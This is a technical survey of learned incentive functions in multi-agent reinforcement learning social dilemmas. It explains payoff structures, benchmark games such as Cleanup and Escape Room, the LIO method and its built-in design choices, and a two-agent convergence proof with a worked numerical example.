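# Do Learned Incentive Functions Need Built-in Structure to Work Reliably in Multi-Agent Social Dilemmas?

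## Social dilemmas, incentive functions and what counts as built-in structure

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all of them do worse if everyone acts that way. In a shared fishery, for example, any one boat earns more by catching more fish, but if every boat does this, the fish run out. Artificial agents that learn by trial and error, each from its own reward, face the same problem, and they often learn to defect, meaning to make the selfish choice.

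One remedy is to let agents transfer reward to each other. An agent that benefits from others' cooperation gives them some reward for it, and because they learn from the reward they receive, they come to cooperate more often. The rule for these transfers doesn't have to be written by hand, since researchers have built agents that learn it and central planners that learn one for a whole group. It is still unclear how much of the rule a designer has to fix beforehand. With a completely general rule, training might find transfers that no designer would have thought of, but it might also fail to find a good rule, or find one that stops working when the game changes slightly.

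### The dilemma in four numbers

The smallest social dilemma has two players who each choose once, to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs describe it. Both players get R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The usual conditions for a dilemma, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, adopt, are:

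- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both: there is some reason to defect.

Chicken involves only greed, the Stag Hunt only fear, and the Prisoner's Dilemma both. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses the following version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is the reference game from here on. Each cell gives the row player's payoff.

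| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = −1 | S = −3 |
| Defect | T = 0 | P = −2 |

A player gains exactly 1 by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (0 instead of −1) or defects (−2 instead of −3). Yet two defectors lose 4 between them, compared with 2 for two cooperators. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, measure greed as T − R and fear as P − S. Both equal 1 here, so paying a player more than 1 for each cooperative move, and nothing for defecting, makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

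### Dilemmas that unfold over many steps

Fishing a lake sustainably takes a season of decisions, which a two-by-two table can't represent. The standard model for longer interactions is the Markov game. At each step the world is in some state, and every agent receives an often partial observation of it and picks an action. The joint action then determines, perhaps with some randomness, the next state and a reward for each agent. This reward from the environment, before anyone adds incentives, is called the extrinsic reward. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from observations, and its return is the sum of its rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually discounted.

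A single action such as "step left" is neither cooperative nor selfish, so Leibo and colleagues apply those labels to whole policies. In their fruit-gathering game, where an agent can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival, they measured how often each policy fired. They classed policies below one threshold as cooperative, those above a higher threshold as defecting, and those in between as neither, since cooperativeness in such games comes in degrees. They then played policies sampled from the cooperative and defecting groups against each other to measure T, R, P and S. The game is a sequential social dilemma if those values satisfy the inequalities above.

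With more than two players, the table becomes unwieldy. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a Schelling diagram, which plots an agent's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting as two curves against the number of others who cooperate. Fear means that defecting has the higher payoff when few others cooperate, and greed means that it does when many cooperate. For the game to be a social dilemma, universal cooperation must still have a higher payoff than universal defection.

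### Four test games

Most of the evidence on learned incentives comes from the reference game and four others, which differ in what a cooperator gives up and who benefits.

Escape Room is the simplest of these dilemmas. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) designed it in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. Agents move between a start, a lever and a door, which opens only if enough agents are at the lever. An agent loses 1 for moving while too few agents are pulling the lever, and gets 10 for leaving through the open door, which ends the episode. With two agents, the best possible total is 9, because one loses 1 by going to the lever and the other gets 10 for leaving. With three agents, two must pull the lever, so the best total is 8. Agents at the lever get no reward when another agent leaves, so they have no reason to go there without an added incentive.

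In Cleanup, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick in an orchard, but apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river some distance away. An agent that cleans loses time it could spend picking apples, while the benefit goes to whoever is in the orchard. In the versions that Yang and colleagues use, the chance of regrowth falls linearly as waste builds up, from a maximum when the river is clean to zero at a threshold of 60% waste on the small 7-by-7 map and 40% on the harder 10-by-10 map. Every episode starts above the threshold with no apples, so the group earns nothing if nobody cleans.

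In Coin, players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. Each coin has the colour of one of the players and gives a reward of 1 to whoever picks it up. If the colour belongs to another player, that player loses 2. A cooperator therefore passes up 1 to spare someone else a loss of 2. When two agents pick up every coin regardless of colour, half the coins add 1 to their combined reward and half subtract 1, so the total is about zero.

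Harvest is like the fishery problem, but with apples instead of fish. Each apple is worth 1, and apples regrow faster where more of them remain. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a fast reimplementation of several such games, sets the chance of regrowth per step at 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one, and zero with none, so a stripped patch stays bare for the rest of the episode. A player who cooperates gives up an apple now, and everyone who later picks in that area shares the gain.

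Guo and colleagues also measured how much selfishness lowers returns in these games by training agents first on their own rewards and then on a single reward shared by all. The average return rose from 39 to 164 in Coin, from 67 to 420 in the open-field version of Harvest, and from 0 to 970 in Cleanup. A good incentive function has to close roughly these gaps. But partial sharing can do better than complete sharing. The highest return in Cleanup, 1,780, came when each agent valued another's reward at half the value of its own, probably because an agent can learn little from a fully shared reward about whether its own actions helped.

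Researchers differ on what kind of dilemma Coin and Harvest are. Altmann and colleagues treat both games as Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear. Guo and colleagues' Schelling diagrams also show fear in both, but suggest that an agent does better by cooperating when everyone else cooperates. The classification depends partly on which trained policies represent "cooperate" and "defect". It matters because a proof about the Prisoner's Dilemma applies to Coin only to the extent that Coin has the same payoff order.

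### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy so as to earn more. Policy-gradient methods, which most of the work on learned incentives uses, store the policy as a set of adjustable numbers θ, typically the weights of a neural network. After an episode the method shifts θ in the direction

∇θ log π(a | o) × G

for each action a that the agent took on observation o, where π(a | o) is the probability the policy gave to that action and G is the return that followed. Actions with high returns become more probable. In practice the method usually subtracts an estimate of the expected return from G, which makes the updates less noisy. Each agent does this separately and treats the others as part of its surroundings, although they are changing too.

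An incentive from another agent enters this update through G, so it changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it. This delay is the main technical difficulty in learning what incentives to give.

Any learning method also needs an inductive bias, meaning some basis for preferring one rule over another when the data fit both. Ten points on a graph can fit both a straight line and endlessly many wiggly curves, so something other than the points has to select the line. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) explains that a bias makes a method less flexible but reduces the data it needs. According to *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020), a method with too little bias fits noise, and one with too much misses the pattern. Needing a bias doesn't make any particular bias a good one. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out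 that among the rules that fit a given set of data, at least one is wrong about every future case, and a bias could just as well select that one.

### The incentive function and five places for structure

An incentive function maps what an agent observes, usually including the other agents' actions, to rewards for those agents. In a game with N agents, the function of agent i takes i's observation and everyone else's actions and outputs N − 1 numbers, one payment for each other agent. The agent that pays is the giver and the one that learns from the payment is the recipient. Each recipient j then trains on

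total reward of j = extrinsic reward of j + the sum of all payments to j.

In the reference game, such a function can consist of two numbers, a reward for cooperating and a reward for defecting, and it works if the first exceeds the second by more than 1. A central planner fits the same definition, except that it uses a single function to reward every player and does not play the game itself.

"Built-in structure" here means a structural inductive bias, which is anything the designer fixes in advance that limits which incentive functions can be learned or steers learning toward some of them. It can enter in five places.

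The first is the input, because a function can't reward a difference that its inputs leave out. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) presents a learned reward function for a Harvest-like game that takes only the state of the world as input. The function can score a well-stocked orchard highly, but it has no direct access to the actions that kept the orchard stocked.

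Built-in structure can also include limits on the payments, such as whether they can be negative, how large they can be, and whether they must balance. Baumann and colleagues let their planner reward or punish, normally by no more than 3 per player, and in some runs required the payments to sum to zero so that the planner could only redistribute. Such limits can determine whether a solution exists. Without any limit, they note, a planner could eliminate the dilemma by paying each player the sum of everyone else's rewards. A planner that has to learn what to pay may not find this solution, however.

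The mathematical form of the function is also a kind of structure. A table of numbers is enough for a two-by-two game. For larger games, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compare three forms: a weighted sum of hand-made features such as resource availability, a weighted sum of the raw state variables, and a neural network. The network can represent complicated relationships that the weighted sums may miss, but it is harder to fit and needs more data. Functions can also be written as code. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, use a language model to write reward functions this way, reject programs that fail a validity check, and clip the outputs to a fixed range. They tested this on cooking games in which all the players share one goal, so their results provide little evidence about social dilemmas.

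Rules about which agents may exchange incentives are a fourth source of built-in structure. Altmann and colleagues give each agent a neighbourhood and allow exchanges only within it. In Coin, the neighbourhood is all the other agents, while in Harvest it is only those in view. Such rules also affect the second-order social dilemma, which is the temptation to leave the burden of rewarding and punishing to others.

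Finally, incentive functions differ in the objective they are trained to serve. The planner of Baumann and colleagues adjusts its incentives to raise the total reward of all players. In Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), by Yang and colleagues, each agent adjusts its incentives to raise its own extrinsic return, minus a penalty for what it gives away. Two identical networks could learn quite different incentives under these two objectives.

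### Five tests of reliability

A high average score in one experiment is weak evidence that an incentive function works reliably. Five further tests are useful, and a function that passes one may still fail another.

**Agreement across random seeds.** Training depends on random numbers, which set the initial weights, the exploratory moves and often the layout of the game. Repeating it with new seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. When Guo and colleagues trained agents on partly shared rewards in Cleanup, two degrees of sharing gave nearly the same average return, 1,260 and 1,310, but the standard deviations were 87 and 410. More repeats also make occasional failures easier to detect. Yang and colleagues ran Escape Room 20 times and Cleanup 5 times. If a method fails in one run out of ten, five runs will show no failure about 59% of the time.

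Groups of learning agents do not always settle into stable behavior as training continues. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) reproduces an older result in which selfish agents in a Harvest-type game first exhaust the apples, then gradually learn strategies that avoid this. With a different learning algorithm, the agents over-harvested and never recovered. Measuring at only one point in training would have missed this difference.

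**Success when frozen.** Researchers can stop updating the incentive function and let agents learn, or relearn, under it. This is hard because the function can no longer correct its rewards when a recipient's behavior drifts. It must already give the right rewards in situations that its recipients left behind long ago. In *Empirical Robustness Analysis of Learning to Incentivize Other Self-interested Agents*, Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure (2025) tested LIO this way in Cleanup, resetting the agents' exploration once the functions were fixed. A frozen function still gives rewards, but Baumann and colleagues switched their planner off altogether, which tests whether cooperation lasts without them. Cooperation survived in some games but needed continued rewards in others.

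**Survival of changed conditions.** The conditions that matter most are the scale of the rewards, the agents' starting positions and the number of agents. For example, multiplying every payoff in the reference game by ten keeps T, R, P and S in the same order, so the game is still the same kind of dilemma. But an agent now gains 10 instead of 1 by defecting, so a learned payment of 2, which was more than enough before, no longer changes any agent's best choice.

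**No wasted incentives.** An incentive function that produces cooperation can still be a poor one if it rewards useless acts or gives far more than the behaviour requires. Yang and colleagues found that the penalty for giving incentives needs careful tuning. If it is too high, incentives shrink to zero before recipients have learned anything from them, and without it the function may give large incentives that serve no purpose. The planner of Baumann and colleagues learned to limit its incentives. It first rewarded cooperation and, once cooperation was common, switched to punishing defection, so the total incentives it gave shrank as defection became rare.

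### Why "needs structure" is a question of degree

Every learning method has some inductive bias, so no learned incentive function is strictly free of structure. Even a large neural network trained on raw observations has a fixed set of inputs, a training objective and a particular way of searching for good weights. An "unconstrained incentive function" is therefore a general function with as little built-in structure as possible. The practical question is how much reliability a given constraint adds, on which of the five tests, and after how much training. Because inductive bias mainly reduces the amount of data needed, a constraint that is indispensable after ten thousand episodes might be unnecessary after ten million.

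Constraints also differ in strictness. *How to Shift Bias*, a paper on algorithms that adjust their own biases, distinguishes exclusive bias, which removes some rules from consideration, from preferential bias, which only favours some rules over others, so enough evidence can overturn it. A cap on payments is exclusive, while a charge for paying is preferential because a large enough gain from cooperation will outweigh it.

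An exclusive constraint narrows the search the most, but it also does the most damage when it is wrong. Suppose a designer allows only payments between 0 and 3. In the reference game this helps, because any payment above 1 for cooperating is enough and learning wastes no time on needlessly large ones. After the tenfold change in payoffs, cooperation requires a payment above 10, which no amount of training can produce under this constraint.

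## How an agent learns to pay others, and the structure already in the method

Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO) is the best-known method for learning an incentive function. Each agent's incentive function is a neural network trained to raise that agent's own extrinsic return. The designer doesn't specify which acts to reward, but how free the function is still depends on details of the training and the test games, many of which Yang and colleagues give only in their appendix. LIO is easiest to understand as a fix for a problem with a simpler method.

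### Why paying is hard to learn as an ordinary action

The simpler method adds "give reward" to an agent's list of actions, and the agent learns when to use it through ordinary reinforcement learning. Lupu and Precup (2020) introduced this method in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and called it gifting. They gave ten agents in Harvest a gifting beam, which splits a reward of 1 equally among all agents in range, and compared three versions. In zero-sum gifting, the giver loses 1 reward for each gift. With a fixed budget, each agent can give away 40 per episode without losing any of its own reward. With a replenishable budget, an agent can give away 1 for every two apples it picks.

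Under both budgets, the agents collapsed just as agents without gifts did, overharvesting from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500 of training. The zero-sum agents avoided the collapse and reached their best return nearly 2,000 episodes earlier. But the gifts may have helped partly by accident, through the game's tagging beam, which removes a rival for 25 steps. Because training makes agents try random actions, a zero-sum agent kept giving away reward whenever someone stood in range, and Lupu and Precup think it learned to tag others to avoid this. It could then already aim well when apples ran short and the group needed fewer harvesters. Zero-sum agents also showed some sign of restraint, becoming greedy more slowly in tests with gifting and tagging switched off. Still, under all three rules the agents had nearly stopped giving by the end of training.

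Gifting looks more promising where the main obstacle is fear. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) applies it to games with a safe action that earns less and a risky action that can earn more. An agent can give part of its reward to another agent to reduce the risk.

Yang and colleagues argue that when the obstacle is a cost the recipient has to bear, the giver faces a timing problem. If the first agent in the two-player Escape Room pays the second 2 for pulling the lever, the giver bears the cost at once. The recipient, however, finishes the episode with the policy it began with, and it pulls the lever more often only after many updates, usually spread over many episodes. Ordinary policy-gradient learning evaluates an action by the return that follows it in the same episode. For a payment, that return includes the cost and almost none of the benefit, so the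 agent has no good reason to keep paying.

Yang and colleagues tested this argument with two baselines built on a standard policy-gradient agent. At each step, PG-d can give each of the other agents a fixed reward or nothing, while PG-c can give any reward up to a cap. In Escape Room, these agents sometimes got a partner to pull the lever, but the outcome varied widely over 20 runs.

A third baseline supports the explanation more directly. Yang and colleagues built it for an asymmetric Escape Room, in which one agent can only go to the door and the other only to the lever. The giver keeps its policy fixed for many of the recipient's episodes, then learns only from its average extrinsic reward in test episodes at the end. With this longer horizon, giving rewards as an ordinary action led to cooperation, though much more slowly than LIO, while a policy-gradient giver with the usual horizon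 never reached cooperation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because the recipient was also a simpler and faster kind of learner.

### Learning through the recipient's update

LIO deals with the delay by waiting for the recipient to learn and then measuring what changed. The technique comes from work on single agents. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) used it to tune settings such as the discount factor, which determines how much an agent values later rewards. The agent updates its policy on one sample of experience, measures the new policy on the next, and then works out how a slightly different setting would have changed the update and therefore the result. This is online cross-validation, and a gradient that passes through a learning step is a meta-gradient. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng,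 Oh and Singh, 2018) applied a similar idea to an extra reward that an agent gives itself. In LIO, one agent learns the reward function and a different agent learns from the reward.

Each cycle of training begins with an episode in which all agents act and pay each other. Write ηᵢ for the adjustable numbers in giver i's incentive function. Recipient j's total reward at each step is

rⱼ = rⱼ(env) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ; ηᵢ)

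This is the extrinsic reward plus all payments received, as defined earlier. The payment pᵢⱼ depends on the giver's observation oᵢ and on a₋ᵢ, the actions of all other agents.

The recipient then makes an ordinary policy-gradient update with learning rate β:

θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + β Σₜ ∇log πⱼ(aⱼ | oⱼ) Gⱼ

Because the return Gⱼ includes the payments, the new policy θ̂ⱼ depends on ηᵢ. If the giver had paid slightly more for pulling the lever, the recipient would now be slightly more likely to pull it.

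Next, the agents play a second episode with their updated policies, and the giver adjusts its incentive function to increase

Jᵢ(ηᵢ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r̂ᵢ(env) ] − α Σₜ γᵗ |pᵢ|

The first term is the giver's expected extrinsic return in the new episode, discounted by γ. It excludes payments from others because the giver's policy already learns from those. The second term penalizes the payments the giver made in the first episode, where |pᵢ| is the sum of their sizes at a step and α sets the weight of the penalty.

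To increase the first term, the giver needs to know how its payments affected its return. They did so only by changing the recipients, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors for each recipient:

∇ηᵢ (return of i) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (∇ηᵢ θ̂ⱼ)ᵀ ∇θ̂ⱼ (return of i)

The first factor is the change in the recipient's new policy for a small change in the incentive function. It follows directly from the update formula, since the only part that depends on ηᵢ is the return:

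∇ηᵢ θ̂ⱼ = β Σₜ ∇log πⱼ(aⱼ | oⱼ) (∇ηᵢ Gⱼ)ᵀ

The second factor is how much the giver's extrinsic return changes when the recipient's policy changes slightly. The giver estimates this from the second episode using the usual policy-gradient formula, but with the recipient's actions and the giver's own returns.

In the reference game, the giver gets 2 more if the recipient cooperates than if it defects, whatever the giver does (−1 instead of −3, or 0 instead of −2), so the second factor always favours more cooperation. A higher payment for cooperating moves the recipient's update toward cooperation, and a higher payment for defecting moves it away. Multiplying the factors therefore raises the payment for cooperating and lowers the payment for defecting. This is the core of the proof by Yang and colleagues that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation in this game.

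*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) points out that LIO's payments don't reduce the giver's own reward. The incentive function creates them as new reward for the recipient. Yang and colleagues deliberately don't train the giver's policy on the charge for paying, because the policy doesn't decide on payments. As a result, only the term weighted by α discourages waste. LIO also accounts for just one recipient update, and Yang and colleagues leave the longer-term effects of incentives as an open problem.

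The method also requires the giver to know a lot about the recipients. In the basic version, each giver has access to the others' policy parameters and gradients. A more decentralised version fits a model to the recipient's observed actions to estimate those parameters, then simulates a learning update on that model. This version also solved Escape Room with two and three players, but more slowly. The giver still needs to know what the recipient observes, which rewards it gets and that it learns by reinforcement learning. A conference reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper remarked that, on a stricter definition, a method that uses other agents' actions and the global state isn't decentralised.

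### How LIO differs from shaping through moves

LIO belongs to a family of methods called opponent shaping, in which an agent tries to influence what others learn. The first of these was LOLA, by Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. A LOLA agent has no way to pay anyone and has to shape others through its moves. With two agents, the first one maximises

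V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where V₁ is its expected return and Δθ₂ is the next learning step it predicts for the other agent. That step depends on how the first agent plays, so the first agent can choose a policy that makes the other learn something useful to it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move. A player that defects then loses the other's cooperation in the next round. Ordinary learners in the same game mostly end up defecting.

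This approach is difficult because a single policy has to earn reward and teach the other agent at the same time. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed a game in which this fails. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways. Each finds it easier to pedal forward, but the bicycle moves only if one of them pedals backward. Each LOLA rider pedals forward, expecting the other to adapt, and both end up worse off than at any of the game's stable solutions. LIO teaches through a separate function, so its policy is free to maximize reward. Yang and colleagues suggest that this makes shaping more flexible and stable. The tandem result doesn't show whether LIO avoids the failure, because it concerns games with fixed rewards, and LIO keeps changing the rewards as it learns.

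The two methods also differ in timing. LOLA predicts the other agent's learning step before it happens, while LIO waits until the recipient has updated its policy and played a new episode. To test whether this wait matters, Yang and colleagues built a variant of LIO that uses the same episode for both updates. In the asymmetric Escape Room, the giver earned less with this variant, its results varied more, and it gave larger incentives than necessary. This is good evidence for using a new episode (online cross-validation) in particular, because the variant keeps the separate incentive function and changes little else.

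Evidence that LIO beats LOLA is more mixed. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LIO only matched the version of LOLA that learns from sampled play, and came close to the version that uses exact gradients. For Escape Room, Yang and colleagues added reward-giving actions to LOLA, which sometimes succeeded but varied a lot between runs. When LOLA was paired with an ordinary learner in the asymmetric game, it found the cooperative solution in 2 runs out of 20. A separate channel for payments seems to help most when an agent has no other move that would reward or punish the other agent.

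Later work on opponent shaping has mostly done without such a channel. For example, Advantage Alignment, a 2025 method used in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), adjusts how strongly an agent reinforces its own actions based on how they affect the other agents' gains. It works with more than two agents and with partial observations.

### What LIO achieved in 2020

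Yang and colleagues ran the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma 20 times, with 60,000 episodes of five rounds each. Two LIO agents came close to a combined reward of −2 per round, the value for mutual cooperation. When they paired one LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the ordinary learner cooperated, the LIO agent defected, and the combined reward was near −3. The incentives served the giver's objective, but the group did worse than with two LIO agents. Something similar happens with other shaping methods. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), the language-model agent doing the shaping earned more than its opponent in every game.

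In Escape Room, also with 20 runs, LIO approached the best possible totals of 9 for two players and 8 for three. It also reached the optimum with five players, three of whom have to pull the lever. Agents without incentives stayed at the start or went straight to the door, and their combined return was negative. Yang and colleagues sorted the LIO agents by their final behaviour into "cooperators", who preferred the lever, and "winners", who preferred the door. Cooperators received payments for pulling the lever and very little for anything else. Payments to winners faded because the other agents gained nothing from making them and learned to avoid the charge.

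In the asymmetric version of the game, an agent loses 1 for moving to the lever, so a payment has to exceed 1 to make the move worthwhile. Yet the recipient's average reward, payments included, ended up below zero. According to Yang and colleagues, the payments didn't need to stay above 1 because the recipient had already come to prefer the lever and by then explored too little to discover that staying put was better. LIO learned to give smaller payments, which saves incentives, but the payments at the end of training might not persuade a new recipient that has never learned to prefer the lever.

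Cleanup was the hardest test and had the fewest repeats. Yang and colleagues ran it 5 times on each of two maps, 7 by 7 and 10 by 10, with two agents and episodes of 50 steps. They compared LIO with actor-critic agents, which are policy-gradient learners that also estimate expected returns, in versions with and without reward-giving actions. They also compared it with inequity-averse agents, which receive a built-in penalty when they earn more than others. A single central learner trained to maximise the joint reward provided an approximate upper limit.

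LIO came close to this limit on both maps and collected clearly more apples than the other methods because its agents divided the labour. One stayed at the river and cleaned, while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Actor-critic agents also learned to clean, but then both competed for the apples. Recordings on the project's web page, *Learning to Incentive Other Learning Agents*, show that the inequity-averse agents cooperated to some extent but did not fully specialise.

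To find out what the incentive function had learned, Yang and colleagues tested a harvester at different points in training with three scripted partners. One partner cleaned waste, one fired its cleaning beam but missed, and one only moved around in the river. On the small map, after 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the harvester paid the successful cleaner much more than the one that missed. After 40,000 episodes it was paying for misses as well. Its real partner had probably stopped missing by then, so the training data no longer reinforced the distinction. The total reward in the game doesn't reveal this problem as long as the partner behaves well.

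One reviewer asked for experiments with more agents, and another asked for a systematic test of different values of the charge α, suspecting that the clear split into roles depended on it. With a lower charge, the roles might become less distinct and the group might earn less. The five-player Escape Room experiment partly met the first request. Yang and colleagues did not publish a full sweep over α, though they describe it as a sensitive setting. The code for the method and the baselines is public as *Learning to Incentivize Others*.

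### Where the method has built-in structure

The following settings, most of them from the appendix, differ between the games.

| Setting | Prisoner's Dilemma | Escape Room | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payment to one recipient per step | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight α of the charge for paying | 0 | 1, with its own learning rate | 0.0001 |
| Share of random actions, first to last | 100% to 1% | 50% to 10% (two players) or 30% (three) | 50% to 5% |
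| What the function receives about others' actions | the action | the action | whether they fired the cleaning beam |

**Inputs.** The last row contains the strongest constraint. In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues replaced the other agents' actions with a vector that marks whether each agent fired its cleaning beam. Most of an agent's actions are movements, and only firing the cleaning beam can produce a public benefit. The designers had therefore singled out the action that matters, so the network didn't have to discover it. The network still had to learn to reward it, and needed the image to tell a hit from a miss.

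The vector can't fully explain LIO's success, since the actor-critic baseline with continuous payments also received it and did worse. But an incentive function that worked without it would be more general, and Guresti and colleagues later found LIO sensitive to whether the function has such a bias. Escape Room provides similar but milder help. All agents commit to their actions and disclose them before anyone pays, so a giver knows which actions it is paying for. It also sees the total incentives the other agents have received so far in the episode.

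The network's output passes through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and is then multiplied by the cap, so payments can never be negative. A LIO agent can withhold a reward but can't fine anyone, whereas the planner of Baumann and colleagues saved on incentives by switching to punishment. In the reference game the restriction does little harm, because only the difference between the two payments matters. It matters more where defection is rare, because a fine for defecting would then cost almost nothing, while a reward for cooperating has to be paid repeatedly.

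Choosing the caps of 3, 2 and 2 also required knowing the payoffs in advance, because Yang and colleagues wanted incentives to be able to outweigh any penalty or lost opportunity from cooperating. The cap of 3 leaves ample room in the reference game, but not after the tenfold change in payoffs discussed earlier. The sigmoid also affects the start of training. An untrained network usually produces values near zero, which the sigmoid turns into about one half, so a new LIO agent probably begins by rewarding everyone with about half the cap, whatever they do. It then learns mostly which rewards to reduce, and recipients get noticeable rewards from the first episode.

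LIO is least constrained in the mathematical form of its incentive function. The function is a small neural network with no hand-made formula for payments. It has two hidden layers in the simpler games and an additional image-processing layer in Cleanup. Because it has no memory, each payment depends only on what the agent observes at the current step. It can therefore reward past cooperation only when the observation includes it, as the Prisoner's Dilemma observation does for the previous round.

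Any agent may reward any other, at any distance, and the recipient can't refuse. The only restriction is that an agent can't reward itself, which Yang and colleagues enforce by setting that output of its incentive function to zero. Otherwise, an agent could escape the dilemma by learning to reward itself for cleaning the river. The restriction also simplifies the mathematics. LOLA ignores a gradient term that is generally not zero, but the corresponding term in LIO is zero because an agent's incentive function never affects its own policy.

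The training objective includes a charge for paying, and the weight on that charge is different in every game. The weight was zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the agents learned to cooperate in a setting where payments cost them nothing. In Escape Room, the charge had a separate optimiser, with a learning rate one tenth of that for the rest of the incentive function. Results are so sensitive to the weight that a designer has to find a suitable value by trial and error for each new game.

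The exploration floor fits the five categories less neatly. Each LIO agent follows the policy

(1 − ε) π(a | o) + ε / (number of actions)

which means that it takes a random action with probability ε. This share falls during training but never reaches zero. The floor isn't part of the incentive function, but it determines the episodes on which the function's objective depends, so it belongs best with the objective. Early on, it makes sure that recipients sometimes cooperate and givers can see what that is worth. Later it keeps recipients from becoming perfectly predictable. Yang and colleagues credit it with keeping the payments correct in Escape Room, where three players kept taking random actions 30% of the time, and they suggest that too little exploration let the Cleanup function forget about misses. The designers chose this setting for givers and recipients alike. An agent that had to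 pay strangers couldn't count on them to keep exploring.

Yang and colleagues also made Cleanup simpler than the usual game. They removed the turning actions, so all agents face upward, and disabled the beam for tagging other agents. They also let each agent see the whole map. These changes reduce what the network has to learn without limiting which incentive functions it can represent. With the full map in view, a giver can always see the river and check the result of cleaning. Without the tagging beam, which Lupu and Precup's agents used to protect their orchard, payment is the only direct way to influence another agent.

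Yang and colleagues point out that the fixed orientation makes the dilemma harder, because an agent has to walk to the river to clean and can't do it from among the apples. But it also makes the cleaner easy to recognise by its position and leaves the agents with fewer actions to explore.

The best-known learned incentive function already had built-in structure. It chose how much to reward other agents, but its designers had matched the range of rewards to the payoffs and tuned the charge for giving them, and the method used knowledge of how the recipients learned. The amount of built-in help varied by game. In Escape Room, the function received every action as input and had to learn that pulling the lever was the one to reward. In Cleanup, the only one of the three games with image observations and a large map, the designers gave the function an input that identified the behavior to reward.

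## What can be proved about learned incentives

LIO has one convergence proof, which covers two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers have proved convergence for wider classes of games, but for methods with more built-in structure. A proof in this area can show that a good incentive scheme exists, that the chosen incentive function can represent it, or that learning will find it. Learning can fail to find a good scheme even when one exists and the incentive function can represent it.

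A good scheme exists for the reference game. Baumann and colleagues' scheme adds the other player's reward to each player's own, so both players receive −2 if both cooperate, −3 if only one does and −4 if neither does. Each player therefore gains 1 by cooperating, whatever the other does.

A good scheme is also easy to represent here, since it needs only two numbers, such as 2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. But a function that receives only the state of the world can't represent any working scheme, because a game with a single move always has the same state.

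Incentive schemes are hard to learn because payments bring benefits only after the recipients have learned from them. A large neural network can represent almost any scheme, but that doesn't make a good one easier to learn.

### The proof for two LIO agents

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in a version of the reference game where agents ignore earlier rounds. Agent 2's policy is then a single number θ₂, its probability of cooperating. Agent 1's incentive function consists of two numbers, a reward C when agent 2 cooperates and a reward D when it defects.

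Agent 2's expected reward per round is then

θ₁θ₂(−1 + C) + θ₁(1 − θ₂)(0 + D) + (1 − θ₁)θ₂(−3 + C) + (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)(−2 + D)

The derivative with respect to θ₂ is C − D − 1. Agent 1's own behaviour drops out, because defecting gains exactly 1 against either move. A gradient step therefore changes agent 2's probability of cooperating by

Δθ₂ = a (C − D − 1)

where a is a positive constant that combines the learning rate and the discounting. Agent 2 becomes more cooperative only if the gap between the two payments exceeds 1.

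Agent 1 then adjusts its payments to increase the extrinsic reward it will get after agent 2's step. It gets 2 more per round when agent 2 cooperates. Raising C by one unit raises agent 2's new probability of cooperating by a, and raising D by one unit lowers it by a. If agent 1's own constant is b, each update adds 2ab to C and subtracts 2ab from D, so the gap between C and D grows by 4ab. Because this increase never shrinks, the gap eventually passes 1, and after that agent 2's probability of cooperating rises until it reaches 1. The same argument applies with the agents swapped.

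Suppose the gap starts at 0 and grows by 0.2 per update, a is 0.1, and agent 2 starts with a probability of 0.5.

| Update | Gap | Probability of cooperating after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.26 |
| 11 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 2.6 | 0.92 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 1.00 |

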